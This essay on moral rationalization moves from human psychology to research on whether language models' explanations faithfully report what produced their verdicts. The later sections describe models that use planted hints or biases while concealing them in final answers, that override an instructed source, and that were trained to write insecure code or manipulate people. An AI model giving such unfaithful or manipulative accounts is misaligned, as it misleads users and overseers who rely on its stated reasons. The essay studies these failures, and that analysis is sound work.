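The trading game proposed for studying adoption could also test whether reasons improve decisions. Players would again learn to disclose defects without seeing why hiding them loses money. In one version, they would lose money only when a buyer inspected the goods and found the defect. In the other, the game would fine them for hiding defects just as often, but the fines would not depend on inspections. Players should develop much the same aversion to hiding defects in both versions, and many would probably explain it by saying that buyers find out, which would be true only in the first version.

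After the training, the researchers would ask some players to explain their choices, give others a demanding memory task to keep them from doing so, and leave the rest alone. Everyone would then play for money under the rules of the version they had trained on, but they would now see which buyers could inspect. If Cushman is right, players who explained themselves should earn more than the distracted players in the first version. In the second version, they should earn less than the distracted players, because they would hide defects from buyers who couldn't inspect and pay the fines. To test Saxe and Nettle's third prediction, the researchers could ask the players they had left alone how often they had tried to explain their choices, and compare their answers with their earnings.

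The experiment would also need people who had never played and were told only that sellers who hide defects tend to lose money. They might guess that buyers find out. If they then earned as much as the trained players who had explained themselves, the useful reason would have come from common knowledge, and the players' aversion would have added nothing. Nisbett and Wilson would probably expect this result. To check for double counting, the researchers could have some players explain themselves once and others five times, with no new rounds in between, and then ask everyone to bet on how often buyers discover defects. More explaining shouldn't raise the estimate, because it provides no new evidence.

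Any benefit in this game would be only to the player's planning. In the first version, players who worked out the true reason would make the most money by cheating the buyers who couldn't inspect.

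## Whether a constructed reason can justify a moral verdict

Even good evidence that rationalization improves planning wouldn't show that the reasons people construct can justify their moral verdicts, because players in the trading game could become better planners and less honest at the same time.

### Useful, true and right

Someone who says that a constructed reason "works" may mean that it promotes biological fitness, that it is true, or that it shows the verdict was morally right. Cushman argues directly only that such reasons promote fitness. He expects reasons that do so to be true in most cases, but he doesn't claim that they show the verdict was right. He writes that whether greater fitness is the kind of improvement philosophers want "is a question for philosophers".

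A reason can be true and useful but have little to do with morality. If Anna's mother would find out, Anna has a practical reason not to lie to her, just as a burglar has a practical reason not to break into a house with an alarm. Anna's point about trust is closer to a moral reason, provided that she cares about how the lie would affect her mother and not only about what she would lose.

A false reason can also benefit the people who share it, even when it excuses terrible things. In a commentary on Cushman's article, the psychologist Jesse Graham points out that whole groups rationalize what they have done. His example is manifest destiny, the nineteenth-century belief that the United States was meant to expand across North America, which helped excuse slavery and the genocide of Native Americans. A group that believes in its moral superiority may become more loyal and orderly, and so do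 better against its rivals. Graham adds that people who commit white supremacist hate crimes often defend them with appeals to racial loyalty and purity.

Cushman largely agrees. He compares inherited practices to a sparrow's wings, which make the sparrow better off even if they aren't the best possible wings. He thinks traditions deserve some respect for this reason, but he also says that many are morally abhorrent, and that blind respect for them is abhorrent too.

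Cushman also has a more ambitious argument for taking moral reactions seriously. Sceptics such as Joshua Greene ask why someone who has reasoned carefully should ever defer to an intuition, which they see as a rough shortcut at best. Cushman answers, following Hume, that we can't use reasoning to question or improve the goals it serves. Even a person who knew exactly what every action would cause might want the wrong things, and her intuitions could correct her.

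This argument depends on a connection between what promotes fitness and what is right. The connection is plausible for honesty among people who live together, because a habit of deceiving one another would have harmed the same people whose success kept the habit going. It is not plausible for the treatment of outsiders, because the settlers prospered whatever happened to the people whose land they took. The success of the settlers' beliefs is therefore no evidence of whether those beliefs were fair to anyone else.

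### Excuses that survive refutation

Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel object that Cushman makes rationalization look more harmless than it is. In their example, a newspaper seller mistakenly gives Dana a $20 bill instead of a $1 bill in her change. She notices but keeps it, telling herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that some of the papers he sold her last week were wet, and that almost everyone keeps extra change. If she had seen a stranger do the same, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

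Ellis and Schwitzgebel contrast Dana with someone engaged in what they call open exchange, whose stated reason is also what mainly sustains her belief. We can change that person's mind by showing that her conclusion is false, that her reason is false, or that the reason doesn't support the conclusion. Refuting Dana's reasons won't change her mind, because her wish to keep the money sustains her belief. If we point out that a few wet newspapers don't cost $19, she will move on to another excuse. Nobody can challenge the wish itself, because she hasn't mentioned it.

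We can still judge each of Dana's arguments on its merits, however she came by it. The trouble is that she also takes some comfort from having found one at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that she starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely that keeping the money is acceptable. An impartial search would find a plausible justification 90 per cent of the time if it were acceptable and 20 per cent of the time if it weren't, so finding one should raise her estimate to 82 per cent. But Dana keeps looking until she finds something, and she accepts weak arguments. She would succeed 95 per cent of the time if keeping the money were acceptable and 90 per cent of the time if it weren't, so her success should raise her estimate only to 51 per cent. Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that moral questions rarely have straightforward proofs, which makes it easier for a strong wish to affect which arguments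 seem convincing.

Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann give an example in which the stated reason might be true. People with negative automatic associations about overweight people are more likely to favour charging overweight employees higher insurance premiums. They defend the policy as a way to control costs and don't mention their views on body weight. If overweight employees do cost more to insure, the defence is both true and relevant, but the bias still helps explain who supports the policy. Tierney and Uhlmann expect that most of these people would want to correct for the bias if they knew about it, but talking about costs makes it harder for them to notice.

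We could test whether cost really matters to them by asking about employees who ski or ride motorcycles. If those employees cost as much, someone who wants to charge people for the costs they create should charge them too. A study that Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe suggests that prejudiced people might not be so consistent. Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner had people assess college applicants, some of whom had excellent school records and mediocre admission-test scores, while others had the reverse. When an applicant was black, participants who scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to say that whichever of the two was weaker mattered more. An admissions officer who did this could give a respectable reason for every decision, and only someone who compared her decisions would notice that the reason kept changing.

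### Growing into a reason

Dana's excuses and the argument about insurance costs do little except protect a verdict. But Adina Roskies points out that a reason someone adopts can cause her later actions. If Anna comes to care about her mother's trust as a reason not to lie, her brother can argue with that reason next time and may change what she does, although his arguments couldn't when she first refused.

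Walter Veit, Daniel Dennett and their colleagues suggest how putting a reason into words could have this effect. On their view, a belief in the full sense is like a bet or a policy. The person commits herself to treating a sentence as true, and adjusts her other statements and commitments to fit. When Anna says that she won't risk their mother's trust, she is wrong about the mechanism that stopped her, but she may have described a real pattern in her behaviour, and she now has a standard to live up to. Altay and Mercier also think that stated reasons commit people, but they explain this by the potential damage to a speaker's reputation, whereas a person can hold herself to a policy that nobody else knows about.

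Summers (2016), in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, a blog post about his own research, argues that such commitments help people find out which reasons are good. Someone who says he bought a book so he could write notes in it is also endorsing this as a good, though not decisive, reason for buying books in general. He would be unlikely to endorse "because it's purple" in the same way. In the full paper, Summers (2017) describes people as working out which reasons to act on "under practical pressure of rational consistency". A reason that once sounded fine may seem worse if it also supports doing something the person would never do.

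Summers also describes a person who gives up meat for the superficial reason that his best friend has, but tells people that his concerns are ethical. As he repeats this, he may come to see the force of the ethical reasons and end up avoiding meat because of them. Summers accepts that the costs of rationalization may still outweigh such benefits. The vegetarian ends up in a good position because he has come to appreciate reasons that were there all along, and merely repeating them until he believed them would not have been enough.

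Dana's excuses could become her real reasons in much the same way. If she adopts the belief that careless sellers deserve to lose money, she may keep the change next time because of that belief. Her explanation will then be accurate, but she will also have become more dishonest. Adopting a bad reason can make the explanation true and give critics something to argue with, but it can't make the reason good.

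The pressure to be consistent might still lead Dana to reconsider. If carelessness with money forfeits the right to it, her employer may keep any wages she forgets to claim. She would presumably object to that, and would then have to drop the principle or explain the difference. But nothing forces her to make the comparison, and the $19 gives her a motive not to.

Other people can make it for her, which is one reason Lisa Bortolotti is fairly tolerant of confabulation. Bortolotti accepts that explanations like the shopper's remark about brightness are badly grounded, but people who confabulate usually lack the information to do better. Bortolotti argues that giving some explanation, rather than none, supports their sense of themselves as competent and coherent. Bortolotti (2025), in *In the Twisted Fairytale of Human Agency*, adds that people need motivation to pursue any goal, including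 knowledge, and that unrealistically favourable beliefs about themselves can help sustain that motivation.

These benefits to the person's agency don't make her explanation any better supported. Sharing the explanation may do more, because it lets other people question it. In *Confabulation*, Bortolotti discusses a woman who explains away her partner's violence by saying that he didn't mean to push her, or that all couples fight. Since she thinks everything is normal, she talks about it, and other people's reactions may eventually convince her that he is abusing her. Elly Vintiadis objects that in a society where men commonly beat women, nobody is likely to challenge the woman's story. The objection applies equally to Graham's examples. People who believed in manifest destiny had plenty of opportunities to share their reasons, but mostly with fellow believers, who were unlikely to question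 them.

Anna has a more helpful audience, because her brother wants her to change her mind and so has a strong incentive to find the weak points in what she says.

### Letting the verdict go

Reflective equilibrium is a more disciplined way of moving between verdicts and reasons. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) traces the idea to Nelson Goodman, who proposed it as a way to justify principles of inductive logic, and to John Rawls, who made it popular in moral philosophy. When a principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, we may revise either one. For example, Rawls held that people have an inviolable right to freedom of conscience, so a majority that voted to suppress a religion would be acting unjustly. The principle that whatever the majority wants is just therefore has to change, even though it may seem obvious.

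According to *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), the person first excludes judgments made in haste, under duress or out of self-interest. This would remove Dana's verdict about her own $20 and keep her verdict about the stranger, whereas her excuses do the reverse. In the *wide* version of the method, the person also draws on background theories, such as what she knows about psychology or society. The evidence for these theories should be largely independent of the moral judgments and principles she uses them to assess.

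Constructed reasons can easily violate this requirement. The nurse who refused to lie to a patient about his scan first thought the explanation about later harm was 30 per cent likely to be correct, then raised this to 53 per cent because she had refused. If her refusal came from a sound aversion, it may be evidence that lies harm patients. But she can't then cite the extra 23 points to show that her aversion was sound, just as we can't check a thermometer against a temperature we read from it. She can cite the original 30 per cent, because it rested on other things she knew. People make the same mistake when they decide that a child must be in danger because they disapprove of the parent's affair, and then condemn the parent for the danger.

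The nurse also refused to tell a dying man, falsely, that his brother had phoned, and this case shows how reflective equilibrium can lead someone to reject a verdict. She could ask patients what they would want in his place. If most said they would want the truth, her refusal would gain support independent of her aversion. If most said they would want the comfort, and she could find no other objection to the lie, she might conclude that she had been wrong to refuse. Cushman leaves open how people decide when to dismiss a reaction, but by using reflective equilibrium the nurse would at least know where to look for evidence.

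The method doesn't guarantee her an answer. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) presents the wide version as an ideal of making one's justification transparent to others, and denies that it is anything like an algorithm for moral decisions. Agreement between verdicts and principles also proves little by itself, since a slaveholder's verdicts and principles might agree perfectly. The method rules out his judgments because they serve his interests and rest on beliefs about enslaved people that he has no independent evidence for. But he would have to notice this, and people are bad at noticing such things about themselves.

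The unnoticed shifts that Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak describe make the problem worse, because their result can look like reflective equilibrium. Someone may feel that everything fits together because she now gives inconvenient considerations less weight, and she would feel the same if she had considered them fairly.

### If the reason failed

A better sign is whether the person keeps her verdict when a reason for it fails. Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two tests for rationalization. The first is whether she would have been about as confident in her conclusion if the reasons she gave hadn't been available. The second is whether those reasons would have convinced her if she hadn't favoured the conclusion. Dana would have found other excuses, and she wouldn't have accepted these ones from a stranger, so she is rationalizing by both tests.

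Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer these as ways of diagnosing rationalization, not as a definition. Even a determined rationalizer may give up if she can't find a minimally plausible excuse, and sometimes she will find an excellent reason that would have convinced anyone. People may also be right to keep a conclusion after losing a reason for it. If ice-cream manufacturers publish a study showing that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life, we are entitled to suspect it and look for the flaw. If we guess that healthier people were assigned to eat the ice cream, and we turn out to be wrong, we should be a little less suspicious, but we needn't believe the study.

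So when one of someone's reasons fails, we need to know whether she keeps her verdict, but also whether her confidence drops at all and whether anything would make her abandon the verdict. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) takes a person's considered opinion to be the one that stays stable once she has taken in all the relevant arguments. It calls a claim untenable if a decisive argument always defeats each argument in its favour. Dana's opinion is stable too, but only because she replaces each failed excuse without taking in the argument against it. If she admitted that bad arithmetic doesn't forfeit a man's money, that $19 is too much for some wet newspapers, and that other people's dishonesty doesn't excuse hers, she would have no defence of her verdict left.

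Anna's brother can test her reason by mentioning that their mother is moving abroad. If Anna still refuses and looks for another reason, the risk of discovery didn't sustain her verdict. But that wouldn't show that she is like Dana, who has money at stake. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is often legitimate, and that a person may have good grounds for favouring a conclusion in advance. In a blog post, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) also consider whether people's intuitions in ethics are more trustworthy than their reasoning.

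If Anna's intuition is trustworthy, though, the intuition itself supports her verdict, and she would do better to cite it. She could tell her brother that lying to their mother seems wrong to her even if nobody finds out, and that she thinks this reaction deserves some weight. He could then ask whether she learned the reaction from seeing people hurt or from being caught, and she would have to admit that she doesn't know.

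## Whether AI explanations of moral verdicts report what produced them

Anna could also describe her brother's request to a chatbot and ask whether it would be wrong to tell their mother that he was ill. Suppose the chatbot says it would, because their mother might find out and stop trusting them both. Anna gave the same reason, and it is no better or worse coming from a chatbot. But, as with Anna, it is unclear whether the risk of discovery produced the verdict or the chatbot would have condemned the lie anyway.

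### How a model learns verdicts and reasons

A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of writing, including passages in which people condemn lies, excuse them and explain why. Then people, or another model applying written principles, rate its answers, and the developers adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This second stage, a form of reinforcement learning, leaves the model in roughly the position of Anna at the age of five. Each rating slightly changes the numbers inside the model, but the model contains no record of which answers earned which ratings, or why.

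Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that raters see a model's reasons as well as its verdict, and so reward answers that mention human rights, universal principles and preventing harm, whether or not these influenced the verdict. They gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models and used another model to sort more than 600 answers into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the answers, compared with about 20 per cent for people. The models gave much the same high-stage reasoning about stolen food as about a runaway trolley.

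In some models, the reasons also seemed to belong to a higher stage than the choices. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it looks, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and someone can defend the same choice at almost any stage. The study also doesn't establish that ratings caused the high-minded style, since a model's type of training made no significant difference. But if nearly every answer comes with a high-minded reason, we can learn little from the reason about how the model reached that verdict.

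Arithmetic offers a clearer case of a model doing one thing and describing another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One series of steps approximated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them. The model's explanation justifies the answer, since the schoolbook method does give 95, but it doesn't report how the model got there. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people similarly explain themselves with theories they have picked up from their culture.

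An explanation that a user requests after the verdict can't have influenced it. But many recent models, known as *reasoning models*, generate a long *chain of thought* before they answer. A model generates each word based on what it has already written, so a chain of thought can influence the verdict, though it may not. The user often sees only a shorter final answer, which may contain a separate explanation.

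### Changing one detail at a time

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers change one detail of the question, see whether the verdict changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that detail. Suppose they ask a chatbot about Anna's case 100 times as it stands and 100 times with a sister in place of the brother. It condemns the lie 90 times for the brother and 60 times for the sister, and never mentions the sibling's sex. About 30 of the 90 condemnations then depended on the sibling being male, and their explanations left this out. The other 60 would probably have happened anyway, so their explanations may be accurate, but the figures don't show which verdicts belong to which group.

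The test can detect only the influences that researchers think to vary. An explanation can also pass simply by listing every detail of the case, whether or not it affected the verdict.

The method became well known in 2023, when Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that biased them towards particular answers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the models generally rationalized those answers without mentioning the bias. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, by planting hints about the answer in the question. The models used the hints but usually did not acknowledge this in their chains of thought. On average, Claude did so about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

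*Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models and found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. The researchers counted acknowledgments by searching for words such as "professor" and "grader", so a passing mention of the hint would count even if the model didn't admit to relying on it. The first figure therefore doesn't show that models have become more open since 2025. The gap between the two figures is more informative. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

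*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found the same pattern. In 55.4 per cent of cases the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer, while the reverse almost never happened. The models disclosed following someone's opinion more often than using hints that involved something unethical.

Giving an explanation like this is closer to noting one reason privately and stating another in public than to human confabulation. The models had just generated text that mentioned the hint, whereas a shopper who confabulates doesn't know that position influenced her. The explanation is still just as misleading to a user who sees only the final answer.

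Researchers can also insert a reason into the chain of thought. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted instructions to omit an expected item, such as Einstein, from the answer. Some gave an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans, and others gave a mild one, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The inserted text affected the answers, but the models didn't disclose it.

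Planted hints are artificial, and newer models fall for them less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that such tests will therefore become less informative as models improve. They quote Anthropic's admission that it had no viable dedicated test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning was faithful. However, unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which leading models might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" At least one of those answers must be wrong, even if the reasoning for it sounds sensible.

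### Moral verdicts that change with the telling

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how much wording affects moral verdicts, using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A model rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways that kept the underlying conflict the same. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then decided whether to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither.

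Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. This is no more than expected by chance, since about 8 per cent changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the story from a neutral first-person or third-person point of view altered 24.3 per cent. Part of that effect may come from removing the forum's slang, which indicates what kind of question the narrator is asking. Even so, telling the same story in a different style may change the verdict.

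In one dilemma, a man tried to steer his girlfriend away from caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the models blamed nobody. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then replaced his closing question, about whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models now blamed him. Claude's explanation called him "paternalistic" and Qwen's called him "judgmental and unsupportive", although he had treated his girlfriend the same way in both versions. It may be reasonable to blame someone more for admitting no fault, but a faithful explanation would then mention his denial, and the passages they quote don't. They didn't count how often explanations left out the changed wording, so their figures measure how much the verdicts changed, but not how often the explanations were unfaithful.

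They also asked for the explanation before the verdict on 100 dilemmas in their original wording, which changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed almost as many, 22.5 per cent, so reasoning before the verdict may have had little to do with the changes. Reasoning models were not much steadier, changing 19.4 per cent of their verdicts in a similar test.

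Mayne and colleagues give an example in which a more recent model cites a principle and then breaks it. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. In both versions the men died, so a preference for sparing women predicts the two choices better than the stated principle. The researchers picked this single dilemma as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

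Developers also use models to judge other models' work, so rationalization by these judges may affect which systems developers build. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small models to choose the better of two summaries. In most tests, the summaries were paraphrases of each other by the same model, but labels attributed one to a language model and the other to older software. When the researchers swapped the labels after the first verdict and left the summaries unchanged, the judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 per cent of cases. In another test, the researchers rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without altering its facts, and 48 to 67 per cent of the explanations used language that fitted the new tone.

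Tapwal and colleagues reduced the rate of changed verdicts to between 5 and 22 per cent by making the judges quote their evidence first and then score the summaries from those notes alone. Some of the improvement probably came from the judges declaring more ties. When they saw no labels, they declared ties for at least 82 per cent of near-identical pairs. The method is promising for summaries, where a judge can quote a fact that a summary left out, but it is less clear what a judge of Anna's lie would have to quote.

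An explanation may also look like a rationalization when it isn't one. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models that departed from a source they had been told to follow. In 65 per cent of Claude's chains of thought, the model first argued that the source was misinformation. The paper calls this a "rationalized override" and describes it as dangerous because it looks responsible to anyone who hasn't seen the instructions. But the chain of thought may be an accurate account of why the model departed from the source. GPT-4o's reasoning more often discussed the document's structure without mentioning the departure, which is a clearer failure to report.

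### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for the cause of an answer directly, often with a *probe*, a simple statistical tool trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that probes could predict a model's final answer before the model wrote any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards a different answer, the model changed its answer and wrote reasoning to support it. Some of this reasoning relied on invented facts or reached conclusions that didn't follow.

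This is stronger evidence than the clipboard trick gave about people in the park, because here the researchers caused the wrong answer themselves and so know what produced it.

Some answers, however, are not settled in advance. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a system that decides whether to act or hold back, and measured how well a probe could predict the decision, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the chain of thought, hardly better than a prediction from the text alone, but 0.98 at the end. The decision seems to have formed late, so the reasoning could have influenced it.

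Probes of a model's internals can sometimes catch a rationalization that a reader of its chain of thought would miss. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) compared cases where a hint had changed the model's answer with cases where the model would have given that answer anyway. A probe told the two apart better than another model that read the chain of thought, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma models and a smaller one for Llama. But *Would this change your answer?* tested explanations of how a small Qwen model behaved and found that tools for inspecting the model's internals gave no advantage over reading the transcript.

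There is still little internal evidence on moral reasoning. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models reason about moral cases in four steps, and used another model to judge how far each step relied on each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. The main theory changed between consecutive steps more than half the time. In two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, probes could predict the mixture of theories from internal activity with 17 to 22 per cent less error than a guess based on the step alone.

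This shows that the models represent something like ethical theories internally, but not that those theories produced the verdicts. The researchers took each reading after the model had finished writing a step, and *Why2Speak* warns that a probe in that position may simply be detecting what the text has just mentioned. Huang and colleagues also tried steering the internal activity towards a more consistent use of one theory. Without steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one theory. Steering increased this advantage in Qwen and removed it in Llama, so it is hard to conclude anything about what the theories do.

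### When the reasoning is needed

The best reason to trust a chain of thought is that the model couldn't have reached its answer without it. A model that has to multiply two long numbers may need to write down the intermediate results, and if someone alters one of them, the answer is likely to be wrong. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it for a task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this dependence by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they changed what followed. It concludes that the difficulty of the task affects how much the reasoning matters.

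This gives little support to explanations of most moral verdicts, because a model can condemn Anna's lie in one word, with no intermediate results to keep track of. The way a model reasons in writing can still affect its moral answers. When Huang and colleagues had six OpenAI models reason through four set steps using any ethical theories, the models gave the expected answer 60.8 per cent of the time. The figure was about 54 per cent when the models reasoned without set steps, and 53 per cent when they followed the steps but were limited to one theory. However, this doesn't show that the reasons a model mentions are the ones that affected its answer.

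Models are also often uncertain about moral questions. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that the more uncertain a model's answer was, the less faithful it tended to be to the supporting steps in the model's reasoning. Its cases were not specifically moral, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results on moral verdicts are consistent with this. When they reworded the story, verdicts that blamed nobody changed 54 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for verdicts that blamed only the other party. People are most likely to ask for advice about unclear cases, where the model's explanation may be least reliable.

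### What a model can report about itself

A model could still give accurate explanations if it had some access to its own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested for such access by inserting the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Some models sometimes detected the insertion and named the concept correctly. VentureBeat reports that Claude succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions, and that Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

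Later work suggests that the ability is real but limited. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detected a moderate share of insertions and never reported one that hadn't happened, so they weren't guessing. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often tell that something had happened without being able to identify it, and then tended to name a common, concrete thing, such as an apple. This resembles human confabulation more closely than a concealed hint does, because the model detects something and fills in the rest with a likely answer.

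Nisbett and Wilson held that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess, and researchers now apply much the same standard to models. Some apparent successes don't meet it. A model can often tell whether its *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its wording is, was high or low, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that the answer follows the style of the text the model has just produced, which anyone could read. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to predict their own behaviour do so better than other models trained to predict that behaviour.

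Mayne and colleagues tested more directly whether models explain their own answers better than outsiders do. They asked 18 models to explain their answers to questions about health, business and ethics, and gave the explanations to other models, which tried to predict the original model's answers to similar questions. A model's own explanations removed 30 to 36 per cent of the prediction errors, depending on the model family. Explanations by an unrelated model that had given the same answer removed 28 to 33 per cent. The models therefore had an advantage in explaining themselves, but an outsider's explanation was about nine-tenths as useful.

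Mayne and colleagues take even this small advantage as evidence of self-knowledge. It might instead reflect similarity, since a model from another family may weigh the same facts differently and so explain the answer less well. An almost identical copy might explain the answer as well as the original model does, without any access to what happened inside the original. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* describes an earlier study of judgments about language in which similarity explained most of this kind of advantage.

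The most direct negative result is in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which inserted an internal "pain state" into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. But the model didn't report the state more often than in matched control conditions, except for one difference of 2.2 percentage points. After training, it could name the state without error. The information was therefore available to the model before training, but the model hadn't learned to put it into words.

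### Where the comparison with people fails

Confabulation requires sincerity, and nobody knows whether a model can be sincere, so "unfaithful" is a safer term than "confabulated" for a model's explanation that misreports what produced its verdict. The comparison with people is useful mainly because both people and models can give a fluent, sensible explanation for a verdict that had a quite different cause.

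Models are much easier to test, however. If researchers asked Anna about the lie a second time, she would remember her first answer and might try to be consistent. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times without it remembering earlier attempts, change one detail each time, and compare each verdict with the reason given for it. The interviews about pushing one man to save five didn't allow this comparison.

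Asking a model what it would have decided without some detail is not a reliable substitute for removing the detail and asking again. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to make decisions about a person as if they didn't know the person's race and gender. This didn't remove the bias, and it moved the answers further from those the models gave when they lacked the information. People can't forget someone's race on request either, but it is easy to delete it from a model's prompt.

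The other major difference makes models' explanations harder to trust. Altay and Mercier think people give reasons to protect their reputations, but people also give many reasons that nobody rewards. Developers may have trained a model on ratings of a vast number of explanations, from raters who could judge how reasonable an explanation sounded but not whether it was faithful. A model's explanation may therefore persuade us because training selected for persuasiveness.

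The same stage of training seems to have some good effects too. Macar and colleagues found that models' ability to detect insertions comes mostly from the training that follows the initial training on text. Mayne and colleagues found signs, in one family of models, that explanations became more faithful during that later training. Researchers might also be able to reward faithful explanations directly. This is fairly simple with an inserted pain state, because they know which report is correct. For a verdict on Anna's lie, they would first have to find out what produced the verdict.

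## When an AI explanation is worth relying on although it was constructed

An explanation that misreports what caused the chatbot's verdict could still help Anna. She might only want to know whether the chatbot would also condemn a lie to her boss, or whether its point about trust is a good one.

An AI's explanation might resemble one of Cushman's useful fictions, wrong about what produced a particular verdict but still a fair summary of what training instilled. Suppose raters marked down hundreds of answers that excused lies to relatives, mostly because such lies damage trust, and the model now condemns any lie to a relative. If it explained a verdict by saying "Your mother might stop trusting you," it would be wrong about what produced the verdict but would capture much of what the raters cared about. Cushman wrote about people, so extending his argument to language models is an inference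 beyond what he claims.

The debate about people suggests three conditions for relying on such an explanation:

1. It predicts the model's verdicts on new cases, which is what Stanford and colleagues think people want from one another's reasons.
2. It guides what the model does later, as an adopted reason guides a person.
3. The training behind the verdict was sound, because Cushman's argument works only if the sources of behaviour favour good actions on average.

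Not everyone needs all three. Someone who wants to foresee the chatbot's next answer only needs the explanation to predict it, while someone who wants moral advice needs the chatbot's training to have been sound, or an independent reason to accept what it told her.

### Values that nobody described to the model

Some researchers have trained models on choices alone and then asked them what they value. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) traces this work to *Tell me about yourself* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025). Betley's team trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour without describing the behaviour, and the models could then report which tendency they had acquired.

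*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments with open models. One model learned to prefer a gamble on a large reward to a smaller certain one, and it described itself correctly every time. Another learned to write insecure code, and it acknowledged this in 85 per cent of its answers. Models that had learned to manipulate people into saying a particular word did less well, at 56 to 66 per cent.

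A very small change to one layer of the model, or a single fixed pattern added to its internal activity, was enough to produce these results. This suggests that whatever pushes a model towards risky choices may also push it towards the word "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. Plunkett and colleagues accept that training may instil a habit of self-description along with the behaviour, without the model examining itself. That possibility matters to anyone studying introspection, but someone who only wants to predict the model's behaviour can ignore it as long as the descriptions match the behaviour.

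A one-word description doesn't predict much, however. Plunkett and colleagues asked models to report how heavily they weighed each feature of a choice. They first trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose on behalf of 100 invented clients, such as Macbeth, who was looking for a flat. The researchers gave each client random weights for five features of the options, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 choices per client but never the weights. The researchers then used new choices to work out how heavily each model weighed each feature, and compared the results with the model's own reports. The table gives the correlations between the two.

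| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on these choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices alone | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports about other clients | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the actual weights, and 0.74 means about 55 per cent. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is around 0.80. The further training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had trained into the models, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

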